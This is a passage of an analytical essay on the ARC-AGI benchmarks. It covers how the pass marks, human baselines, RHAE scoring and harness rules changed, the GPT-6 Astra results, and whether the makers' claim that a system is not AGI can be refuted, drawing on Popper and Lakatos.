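| Condition for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize | 85% | Best team wins in 2026 | Easier |
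| Human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 | Second-best player on each level | Median player on each level, from April 2026 | Easier |
| Most that a level can earn on ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 115%, from April 2026 | Easier |
| Harness for ARC-AGI-3 | One minimal interface | Also a company's own memory features, from September 2026 | Easier |
| Cost of a leaderboard run | Under $10,000 | $17,332 to $49,791 for GPT-6 Astra | Easier |

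### The 85% mark and the price of a run

The nearest thing to an official pass mark for the first two versions was the 85% that a competition entry needed to win the grand prize. The makers' technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* records that nobody claimed the prize in 2024 or 2025, but it gives no reason for the threshold. The figure doesn't match any human result on ARC-AGI-1, where crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks and the two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. It therefore looks like a demanding round number rather than a measure of human ability.

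The makers kept the pass mark at 85% for ARC-AGI-2, although the tasks were harder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, which requires finishing every level of every game. In the same year, the makers dropped the 85% requirement for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize and guaranteed the prize to the best team, because 2026 is the last year of that contest.

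Cost limits have varied too. Entries in the ARC-AGI-2 contest have had a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. Commercial models were allowed far more. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* stated that it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. In November, ARC Prize's testing policy still limited each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. Yet all twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize had published in September cost more, the cheapest $17,332.

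If the makers had enforced the $10,000 cap, Astra would have had no ARC-AGI-3 score. They could reasonably treat the cap as a small non-profit's budget limit, unrelated to whether a model passes. But they also wrote on the leaderboard page that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and they no longer enforce any spending limit.

### Three human scores that measure different things

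The leaderboard's human scores for ARC-AGI-1 (98%) and ARC-AGI-2 (100%) measure different things. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* explains why it is misleading to compare them and conclude that the second version is slightly easier for people. The 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task at least in part, and usually nine or ten people tried each one. As far as the post's author knows, nobody has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks.

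The makers give 60% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 but don't make clear which tasks that figure covers. The LessWrong author estimated the average for the semi-private tasks alone. An average of about 4.8 people solved each task, and at least nine usually tried it, so the average score was at most about 53%. This may understate what people can do, because the foundation paid testers $5 for each solution and gave them 90 minutes rather than a fixed list of tasks, so they earned the most by skipping anything that looked hard.

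ARC-AGI-3 also has an advertised human score of 100%, which means that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). People who stop halfway still earn some credit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on these games.

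| Version | Advertised human score | What it means | Average tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score on 100 private tasks | 64%, public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each task, at least in part | 60%, or at most about 53% on the semi-private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people finished each game | About 48%, public games |

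The averages in the last column come from different groups of people, and the third uses a different kind of score, so their decline does not measure exactly how much harder the tests became. Still, the typical person's result probably fell while the advertised figure rose. The advertised figure rose because the makers changed the measure. The two ARC-AGI-1 testers solved every private task between them, so counting each task that at least one person solved would have given 100% for that version too.

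An AI takes the test alone, but the 100% human baseline is what a group of people could score between them. Most of them would have scored well below that on their own.

Judging by solving times, the second version was also harder for people. The makers now give an average of 30 seconds a task for the first version and 300 for the second, but their earlier paper on the second version gave 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds. The increase was therefore between fivefold and tenfold. Yet they claimed in the launch post for ARC-AGI-2 that it kept "the same relative ease for humans".

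Nobody times the AI against people, so the pass mark does not rise just because people take longer to solve the tasks. But the tasks are supposed to be easy for people, and by 2025 some took several minutes of hard thought, so this part of the goalpost charge is fair. The makers partly reversed the change in ARC-AGI-3. Successful players took a median of 8.1 minutes to finish a whole game of at least six levels, so a typical level took less than a minute and a half.

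### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

On the first two versions, a task was either right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which also depends on how many actions the player needs. The foundation calculates it in five steps:

1. For each level that the AI finishes, count its actions in the game, called a. Thinking is free, however long it takes.
2. Take the human baseline for that level, called h, which is also a number of actions.
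3. Square the ratio of h to a, so that twice the human number of actions earns 25%. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero.
4. Average the levels of the game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the later levels are harder.
5. Average all the games.

The makers limit the score in two ways. They cap what an AI can earn on one level, because an AI that finds a shortcut might need only a tenth of the human actions. They also cap the score for each game at the weighted share of levels finished. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, and the first four levels account for 10. An AI that finishes only those four can earn at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them.

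With k levels finished out of n, and S for the score on a level, the score for a game is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a single level. Its formula, S = min(1.15, h/a)², caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level could earn up to 132%. But in the surrounding text, the makers write that a level scores between 0% and 115%, which means that the cap applies after squaring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15 as the maximum for a level, so the formula is probably a misprint for S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

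Suppose an AI uses twice as many actions as the baseline on level 4 of a five-level game, and 20% fewer on each of the other four levels. It would score 91% for the game with the cap at 115%, 100% by the paper's formula, and 80% under the original rule, which capped each level at 100%.

### The April revision of the baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. In April, the makers replaced it with what they call the upper median. They rank everyone who finished the level by number of actions and use the middle person's result. If the number of people is even, they use the result of whichever of the middle two took more actions.

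Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and an AI takes 30. Under the March rule, the baseline is 15, so the AI scores (15/30)², or 25%. Under the April rule, the baseline is 20, so the AI scores (20/30)², or 44%, for the same performance. To get full marks, it needed to finish in 15 actions before the revision and 20 afterwards.

The March rule also penalized human players. The middle player in the example, who took 20 actions, would have scored 56%, and the slowest would have scored 14%. Critics were right that an ordinary human performance would score well below 100%.

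ARC Prize gave two reasons for the revision, both based on nearly a million scorecards that players had submitted on the public games. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck. The cap of 100% per level also meant that someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% so that good levels could make up for a bad one.

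The revision did not change the baseline for the hardest levels, those that only two or three people finished. The upper median of two or three results is the second-best result, which was already the baseline. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three players reached the end, so the baseline stayed the same for the last level, which carries the most weight.

The median includes only people who finished the level, so it also describes a better player than the median of everyone who tried. In the game bp35, 12 of 14 people never finished, so their results do not count towards the baseline for the last level.

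In the March version of the technical paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 0.37%. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The new baseline raises scores more on some levels than on others, so one model can overtake another without playing differently. The change of leader shows that the ranking meant little when every model scored so close to zero.

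ARC Prize said the net effect was to raise scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Most of the models in the table can't have gained that much, because Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Grok now score less than half a point in total. The figure may be an average over other players and systems.

The revision also included smaller changes. In its change log, ARC Prize lists new versions of 15 public games alongside the new scoring rules but doesn't explain how the games changed. It also set a 24-hour limit on how long a scorecard can stay open, the only change in the log that could make things harder for a player.

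ARC Prize wrote that a score of 100% now means an AI has matched or beaten the median human on every level, which is not quite true under its new cap. An AI could take twice the baseline number of actions on the first level and still score 100% by taking a fifth fewer than the baseline on the others.

The April revision moved the goalposts in the AI systems' favour. The makers eased the standard less than a month after launch, when every leading model scored under 1% and there was no high score to explain away.

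### Objections to the score

An X commentator known as Lisan al Gaib (@scaling01) had listed many of the objections when the benchmark launched. A reader copied them into the Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, where Chollet answered some of them.

Lisan's main complaint was that the makers compared a human score of 100% with an AI score of under 1%, although only the AI score depends on efficiency relative to the second-best human player. In his hypothetical example, a median person who solves 60% of the puzzles and takes 1.5 times as many actions as that player would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or 26.7%. Someone near the bottom, who solves 30% and takes three times as many actions, would score about 3%. He concluded that the makers had designed the score so that an AI playing at human level would get less than 100%.

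Chollet replied that the testers were ordinary people. The foundation had paid about 500 members of the public, many of them unemployed or underemployed, to attend 90-minute sessions. He called the second-best result "very achievable" and expected most readers of the thread to beat it easily.

His reply addresses who the testers were but not Lisan's main point, that even among ordinary people the second-best of ten is well above average. The makers conceded part of this in their April revision, though they credited their scorecard data rather than their critics. They did not change how they advertise the human score.

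Another reader of the thread suggested scoring a hypothetical AI that, for each game, copies the moves of a randomly chosen human tester. This would show how typical human play scores, and he wrote that AI scores are hard to interpret without that number. OpenAI's estimate of 48% is close to what he asked for, at least for the public games. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 read human averages off the makers' graphs and got a rougher range of 40% to 80%.

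The squaring also drew criticism from momom2, who called the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had chosen a calculation to get a striking result, and argued that the score punishes anything below human level quadratically for no reason. The makers explain in their paper that without squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as people would get 50%, which they considered too generous for play that was clearly worse. Chollet added that the formula was inspired by SPL, a robotics measure that reduces a robot's score when it takes a longer path than necessary, and that it was "pretty standard". SPL is standard, but it doesn't square the ratio, so it is a precedent only for counting efficiency.

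Still, the scores at launch were tiny because the models failed to finish levels, not because of squaring. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline number of actions, so squaring can cut the credit for a finished level by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than 2.5% instead of 0.50%. Even with full credit for every finished level, regardless of efficiency, it would have scored no more than 12.5%.

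However, a score that combines completion and efficiency is harder to interpret. A participant in the thread pointed out that 5% could mean an AI had solved a few games efficiently or nearly all of them inefficiently. The foundation could avoid this problem by publishing the share of levels completed next to the score.

Lisan also objected to stopping the AI after five times the human number of actions. Chollet answered that this makes almost no difference, because a level finished that slowly earns under 4%, and that the limit exists only because the runs are expensive. The limit does make little difference to the score on a single level, but an AI has to finish each level to unlock the next. An AI might match the human baseline on the first level of a five-level game, need six times as many actions as the baseline on the second, and then understand the game and match the baseline on the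 last three. It would score about 87% without the limit but under 7% with it, because it would never reach the third level. The foundation's figures don't show how often this happened, since nobody can tell from a stopped run what the model would have done next.

The last group of objections concerned the lack of help given to models. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit an action. Lisan called this "very simplistic". Several readers replied that a test of general intelligence ought to work this way, and human testers got the same prompt. But people saw a coloured screen, while models received the grid as text. One reader described human eyesight as a harness that only people were allowed to use. Chollet joked that the foundation could make conditions equal by requiring robots to come to the testing centre and use a keyboard and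 mouse. The makers' better answer is that Opus 4.6 played a variant of the game tr87 almost perfectly with Duke University's harness. The grid format was the same as before, so the format alone had not prevented the model from playing.

### The rule against harnesses

In April, the makers wrote that the official leaderboard would "not use a harness". Every model would get the same prompt and no tools, and its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. They argued that people who build a harness for known games put their own intelligence into it. The Duke harness that worked well on tr87 left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another public game, bp35. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the foundation was not trying to get the highest possible performance out of models. Chollet wrote in the Hacker News thread that a real AGI could make its own harness if it needed one.

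momom2 disagreed, and compared the ban to forbidding models to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. They also predicted that models would solve ARC-AGI-3 easily once their developers had trained them to build a harness for themselves as the first step of any task.

OpenAI made a more specific complaint in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's researchers examined the records and found two problems with the official set-up. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but had to work out the game again at every turn. It also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, so over time the model lost the record of its earlier moves.

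OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation, whereas the official set-up cuts off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only the public games, which developers can study. But it told the model nothing about the games, and its explanation of the low scores is specific and plausible.

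The foundation first responded that it used one standard method, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But Chollet, according to the website Noqta, would prohibit only harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permit general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

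This is close to what the foundation adopted in September. Its Standard harness is the minimal interface, in which the model selects which notes to carry forward. It appears to be the April set-up under a new name. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks.

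| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

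Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to none under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, and took less than a third of the time.

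The 99.9% score is the best of six results, and the foundation does not average over repeated runs. The score at maximum effort was slightly lower, so differences of about a point between these runs probably mean little.

Many news stories, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The difference between those scores reflects both a better model and a different harness. On the Standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in two months.

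Accepting the Provider Adapter violated the wording of the April policy but mostly fits the reasons for it. The makers wanted to exclude help designed for these games, and retained reasoning and compaction were not designed for them. They also wrote in April that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually move into the companies' own systems. Human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning makes its test conditions more like theirs. However, the adapter prevents a clean comparison between companies, because each model comes with a different memory system.

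This change also favoured AI. Under a strict reading of the old rule, the makers could have reported 62.7% alone, but they published the 99.9% next to it in the first line of results.

### Whether any system has beaten ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize promised to label the harness for each ARC-AGI-3 result, but its results page, in a copy that runs to 20 November 2026, doesn't do so. The page gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, including 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. It also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which can only be Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the later scores near 100% probably come from the Provider Adapter too. The page doesn't confirm this or show whether any later model has beaten Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness.

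The makers defined success in their paper before any of this happened. An AI beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches or exceeds human-level action efficiency on games it sees for the first time, "averaged across all private environments". The definition does not mention a harness. Astra met this standard on the 55 semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, but not with the Standard harness, the closest match to the April rules.

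Even 62.7% may be better than an average person's result. It is well above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, but that estimate is for the public games. The makers have contradicted themselves about which games are harder. In April they wrote that the private games were significantly harder for both people and AI, but in the November policy ARC Prize writes that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores on the official set-up, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April statement better. The makers have released human results only for the public games, so outsiders cannot calculate what the average tester would have scored on the games Astra played.

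The definition also covers games that Astra has not played. Of the 110 private games, the makers reserve 55 for their competition, where entries run without sending the games to an outside company. They will not test commercial models on those 55, because that would send the games to the models' developers. No commercial model can therefore meet the definition as written. The makers have not used this against Astra, and they could fix the problem by changing "all private environments" to "all semi-private environments".

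## Whether the claim "this is not AGI" can be refuted

Critics could object that the makers have left no way to refute their claim that a system is not AGI, even if they had never changed a rule after a pass. The makers say that AGI has not arrived when AI fails a version, and when it passes they say that a pass was never enough and start on a harder version. They have not named a score on any version that would make them call a system AGI. In September 2026 ARC Prize wrote that the series was "designed to evolve in tandem with frontier AI", which a critic will take to mean that there will always be another test.

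People discussing Astra's result online predicted that the cycle would continue for decades. Some defenders of the benchmark accept this description and see nothing wrong with it. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge commented that ARC-AGI follows the philosopher Karl Popper, because its purpose is to refute claims of human-level intelligence and never to prove them, so even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant". The reader added that AI systems always saturate these benchmarks by training on similar games, but anyone who assumes this in advance can attribute any pass to such training.

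### One failure against any number of passes

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper distinguished universal statements from existential ones. Finding one white raven refutes the universal statement "All ravens are black," which no number of black ravens can prove. The same discovery proves the existential statement "There is a white raven," but no search can refute that statement, because the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked.

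The makers' definition of AGI turns the dispute into a pair of such statements:

- "This system is AGI" means that for every task people can learn, the system can learn it as efficiently as they do.
- "This system is not AGI" means that there is at least one task people can learn that the system cannot learn, or learns less efficiently.

One failure is enough to show that a system is not AGI, but even a million passes don't show that it is, because there are always more tasks that people could learn.

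The critics are therefore right about the logic. No finite number of passes can contradict the claim that a system is not AGI, and Popper did not count a bare claim that something exists somewhere as scientific, since nothing could refute it. The reader of The Algorithmic Bridge was half right about Popper, who recommended trying hard to refute claims like "this is AGI" but would not have called a perfect score irrelevant. Popper said that a universal claim is "corroborated" when it survives severe attempts to refute it, which falls short of proof but is the most support such a claim can have.

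However, the imbalance comes from the word "any" in "any skill a human can", and the makers did not contrive it. Everyone who defines AGI as the ability to do whatever people can do has the same problem. When a system isn't AGI, that is also very easy to prove, because one good example is enough.

Until September 2026 the makers could usually point to a task that people found easy and the system failed. When Chollet denied that o3 was AGI, ARC Prize published puzzles that o3 had failed at its most expensive setting, though people found them straightforward. Later systems solved puzzles like these, but that does not make Chollet wrong about o3. The models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026 could not play the games in ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who had denied that those models were AGI was right by the makers' definition. Each denial was about a particular system, so a better system's success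 does not refute it, though critics sometimes talk as if it did.

ARC Prize changed its claim with Astra. It wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which is weaker than saying that Astra is not AGI. It added that Astra's progress helped clarify which capabilities were still out of reach, but did not describe a task that an ordinary person can do and Astra cannot.

Testing can't prove a universal claim, so it is logically safe to decline to call a system AGI. But a person could decline forever, about any system, without giving a reason. To claim that Astra is not AGI, ARC-AGI's makers need to produce a task that people can do and Astra can't.

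### How much a run of passes should count

Passes cannot prove that a system is AGI, but they can limit how often it is likely to fail. Suppose that a system passes n tasks picked at random from a large collection and fails none. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A model that passes n games without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires finishing every level of every game. If it played the 55 semi-private games, the upper limit is about 5%, so it might still fail one in twenty games of the same kind. It would have to pass about 300 games without a failure to lower the limit to 1%.

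Even 300 passes would be weak evidence of how a system would do on tasks unlike these games. The calculation assumes a random sample from everything people can learn, and nobody knows how to draw one. A deliberate search can test the system better than a random sample because searchers look where they expect it to be weak. If capable people search hard for failures and find none, the system has survived something closer to what Popper called a severe test.

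### Chollet's condition for recognising AGI

Chollet proposed such a search in the post on o3, writing that people will know AGI is here when creating tasks "that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". According to TBPN Digest, Knoop likewise said in March 2026 that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test. So the makers have said what would change their minds, which answers the crudest form of the charge.

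Read literally, Chollet's condition has the same problem as the definition. Nobody can observe that creating such tasks is impossible, only that people have tried and failed. The foundation's later wording, that nobody there can find any more such tasks, describes something observable but doesn't specify what counts as an adequate search.

It matters who does the searching, because the obvious candidates all have an interest in the result. The foundation exists to find gaps. Chollet also has a company, Ndea, which Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* presents as a new path beyond deep learning. If a deep-learning model turned out to be AGI, that path would look much less necessary. AI companies know their own models' weaknesses best, but they have little reason to publish a task that makes a new model look stupid. A search open to everyone, with a reward for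 each find, would depend less on any one group's honesty or imagination.

The word "easy" needs a limit too. An ordinary person can fold a shirt, and a language model without a body cannot try. If such tasks count, the search will succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Some tasks may also be easy for people only because of how human eyes work. A machine that failed a few of those would be different from us but no less general.

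In Popper's example, nobody can refute "there is a white raven", but adding "in this cage" makes the claim refutable by looking. The makers could make their claim refutable in the same way, by restricting it to a stated search that ends on a stated date. The numbers below are only suggestions, but some such numbers would have to be set before the search began.

| What the rule has to settle | A possible answer |
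|---|---|
| Who searches | Anyone, with a cash reward for each find and outside judges |
| Which system | One released model, unchanged during the search, with its harness and budget fixed beforehand |
| Which tasks count | Those a person can do with a screen, keyboard and mouse and no specialist knowledge |
| What is easy for people | At least 8 of 10 untrained testers succeed within 30 minutes |
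| What is hard for the AI | It fails at least 8 of 10 fresh versions of the same task |
| How long the search lasts | Twelve months and at least 1,000 candidate tasks |
| What ends the argument | If searchers find fewer than five unrelated kinds of task, the makers call the system AGI |

A rule like this could prove either side wrong. Suppose the makers predicted that searchers would find, by the end of the year, at least five kinds of task that defeat Astra. If searchers found fewer, the makers would be wrong, and if they found five or more, an AI company that had claimed AGI would be wrong.

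The rule requires five unrelated kinds of task because a single odd puzzle should not decide the matter. Under a strict reading of the makers' definition, a system is not AGI if there is even one learnable task it cannot do, but few people would care about a gap that small. It would also help to publish how many tasks the AI failed out of those that people found easy. A system that failed 300 out of 1,000 would still have a large gap, while one that failed 3 would be hard to distinguish from a person with a few blind spots.

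Checking the candidates would be fairly cheap. At the rates the foundation paid for ARC-AGI-3, having ten people try a game costs at most about $180. Astra's runs at maximum effort cost between $315 and $475 per game, depending on the harness. Testing 1,000 candidates, each with ten people and one Astra run, would cost roughly half a million dollars, plus repeat runs on the tasks Astra failed. By comparison, the foundation's prize pool for 2026 is $2 million. Designing the candidates would probably cost more than checking them, since 1,000 is well over twice as many games as the foundation tested for the third version.

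### Whether the revisions predicted anything

A long series of revisions may be honest science or a way to protect a belief. In 1970, Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to tell the difference. He observed that scientists seldom give up a theory after one failed prediction, and thought they were often right not to. They keep the central idea and revise the assumptions around it. In his view, the revision is good science if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true, and bad science if it only explains away the failure.

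Astronomers have defended Newton's theory by supposing that unknown planets existed, with different results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as the theory required. Some astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also failed to move as predicted, astronomers supposed another unknown planet and named it Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed it.

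Since 2019, the makers have kept their central idea that intelligence is efficient learning. Vahdati and colleagues write that each version addresses limitations that progress on the last one revealed, while the focus on fluid intelligence stays the same. That fits Lakatos's account well, but it would fit a failed hypothesis like Vulcan as well as a successful one like Neptune, so the makers' predictions are a better guide to which kind of case this is.

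One of them held up. In the o3 post, the makers claimed that it was still possible to create hard benchmarks without relying on expert knowledge, at a time when it was reasonable to think that only expert questions would still be hard for AI. They then did so twice, with puzzles and games that untrained people could solve and the best models of the day almost completely failed. This success is more interesting than the forecast of o3's score, because the makers could influence that score by how they wrote the puzzles.

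The prediction about action efficiency failed, and the makers replaced it with the observation that a leading model either misunderstands a game or plays it efficiently. They noticed this only after seeing the results, but it can be tested on new games. These models should either fail a level or finish it efficiently, and they should rarely finish after taking three or four times as many actions as a human. If new results fit this pattern, the makers' revision will have led to a correct prediction.

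Chollet's explanation of how models came to score high on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to judge. In Y Combinator's interview, he apparently said that models had saturated the test through training with checkable answers, without necessarily becoming "smarter", according to Summify's automated summary, *François Chollet*. This fits the later failure of models with high ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC-AGI-3's games. But the interview also covers the launch of ARC-AGI-3, so he probably already knew about those failures and was explaining them. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the makers' technical paper on ARC-AGI-3, which counts progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of better reasoning.

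In a later caveat about Astra, the makers noted that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. That is true, but it yields no prediction anyone could check until they say what the model will fail to do in a more open world.

They may still say so, and Lakatos would have allowed them time, because he set no deadline by which a theory must produce a successful prediction or be abandoned. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline the standard has no force, since a defender can always ask for another year. This is a good objection, and it applies to the makers too, which is another reason to fix the length of the search in advance.

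### The fourth version and the forecast for 2030

The foundation does not appear to have released a fourth version by December 2026. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop said in March that the foundation intended to release a new version in each of the next two years if AI progress warranted it. Progress after Astra clearly warrants a new version, so releasing a fourth in 2027 would be on schedule.

People also quote Chollet as expecting AGI around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, a forecast that seems to come from the same Y Combinator interview. The episode's first chapter is called "AGI by 2030?", and Summify reports that he predicted AGI by 2030, coinciding with version 6 or 7. His exact words are uncertain, because Summify's text gets the name of his company wrong. The dates are consistent, since the sixth version would appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030 if the foundation kept releasing one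 a year.

The forecast implies that Chollet expects AI to pass the fourth and fifth versions, neither of which is finished, without being AGI. A critic can fairly call that deciding the result before the test. But the forecast also implies that he expects the search for gaps to end fairly soon. If the foundation is still finding tasks in 2035 that children can do and AI cannot, he will have been wrong. He has not said that passing version 6 or 7 would count as AGI, so the forecast is not a promise about either test.

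### Tests that ordinary people would fail

Chollet's condition refers only to tasks that are easy for regular humans, so the makers' interest in testing recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation is a problem for it.

The makers used to be proud of that restriction. In January 2025, Knoop and Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's (2025) announcement of the new foundation that most frontier benchmarks used "superhuman exam questions", while theirs would draw attention to a gap in "basic human capability". In April 2025, ARC Prize still said its mission was to build benchmarks that highlight what is easy for humans and hard for AI.

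TasteVal, an existing test of AI research skill, shows how different the new kind would be. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that P-Zero Research built it to measure how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. Its eight tasks come from real AI development, such as preparing training data. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explains that each of 20 models received a problem and suggested experiments, a standard coding agent ran them, and the model analysed the results. The researchers compared the models with the best attempts of 24 experts who had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

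Losing to those experts would not have shown that the models lacked an ability ordinary people have. But the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' result with less than half the computing power for its experiments, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The gap between AI and people had therefore already closed on the part of self-improvement that TasteVal covers, which does not include training a new AI or choosing which problem to study.

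The makers' two accounts of AGI lead to different conclusions about tests like this. By their formal definition, AGI can acquire any skill a human can. Some humans learn AI research, so a system that could not learn it would not be AGI. By Chollet's condition, the same failure would be irrelevant, because AI research is not easy for regular humans. The formal definition is much more demanding because it compares a single system with whoever is best suited to each skill, a standard no person could meet.

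A test of self-improvement would also have to distinguish real gains in capability from the exploitation of weaknesses in the test. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that scientists would need a reliable way to do this, in its report on a proposed scale of five levels of self-improvement. The makers would therefore first need a trustworthy measure of general ability, which ARC-AGI was supposed to be. The same article quotes Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, who says that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own hardware. No person can enhance their own brain in this way, so an AI that failed by this standard would not be falling short of people.

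Open-ended innovation is more promising, because ordinary people do it in small ways. A child with a box of unfamiliar toys can invent a game that other children want to play. The makers could build a test around something similar and keep their old condition. Scoring it would be difficult because there is no correct answer. Human judges would have to decide whose game was better, and the result would depend partly on their taste.

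Whether Chollet's condition has been met, dropped or replaced depends on why ARC-AGI's makers turned to the new subjects. If they had looked for easy tasks that defeat Astra and found none, the condition would be met, or close to it, and they ought to say so. ARC Prize has not reported such a search. If they release a fourth version that only experts can pass and cite AI's failures on it as evidence against AGI, without addressing the old condition, they will have dropped it and clearly moved the goalposts. They could instead replace the condition openly, by saying that AGI now requires expert skills and explaining why. So far they have said only that they are exploring these questions, and it is too early to accuse them of dropping anything.

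### Definitions with a finish line

Other researchers have defined AGI in ways that seem to avoid this problem. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) say that an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and make each worth 10% of the total score. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. By this definition, a system that scores 100% is AGI, so one set of results can refute the claim that it is not.

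*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI by levels of performance. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally outperforming all humans. Since the definition doesn't require success on every task, a single failure does not disqualify a system. But Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they recommend a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. A critic who objects to ARC-AGI because its tests keep changing would have to object to this benchmark as well.

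A system may meet a fixed criterion for AGI and still be obviously deficient. If the makers had promised in 2019 that 85% on the first version would be AGI, they would have had to call o3-preview AGI, even though they estimated that it would score about 4% on the second version at its cheaper setting. Most people would have said that the promise was a mistake. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is much broader, so this is less likely to happen with it, but some system may eventually score 100% on all ten abilities and then fail at something simple that nobody thought to include. Hendrycks and colleagues would then have to call the system AGI anyway or revise the definition, and if they revised it, critics would accuse them of moving the goalposts.

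A published threshold for AGI also gives developers a target to train for. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of ARC-AGI that also denies that o3 is AGI, applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some contestants trained on artificial puzzles and submitted hundreds of entries to probe the hidden test, for prizes of under a million dollars. A score that officially made a model AGI would be worth far more to an AI company, which would also have more money to spend on reaching it.

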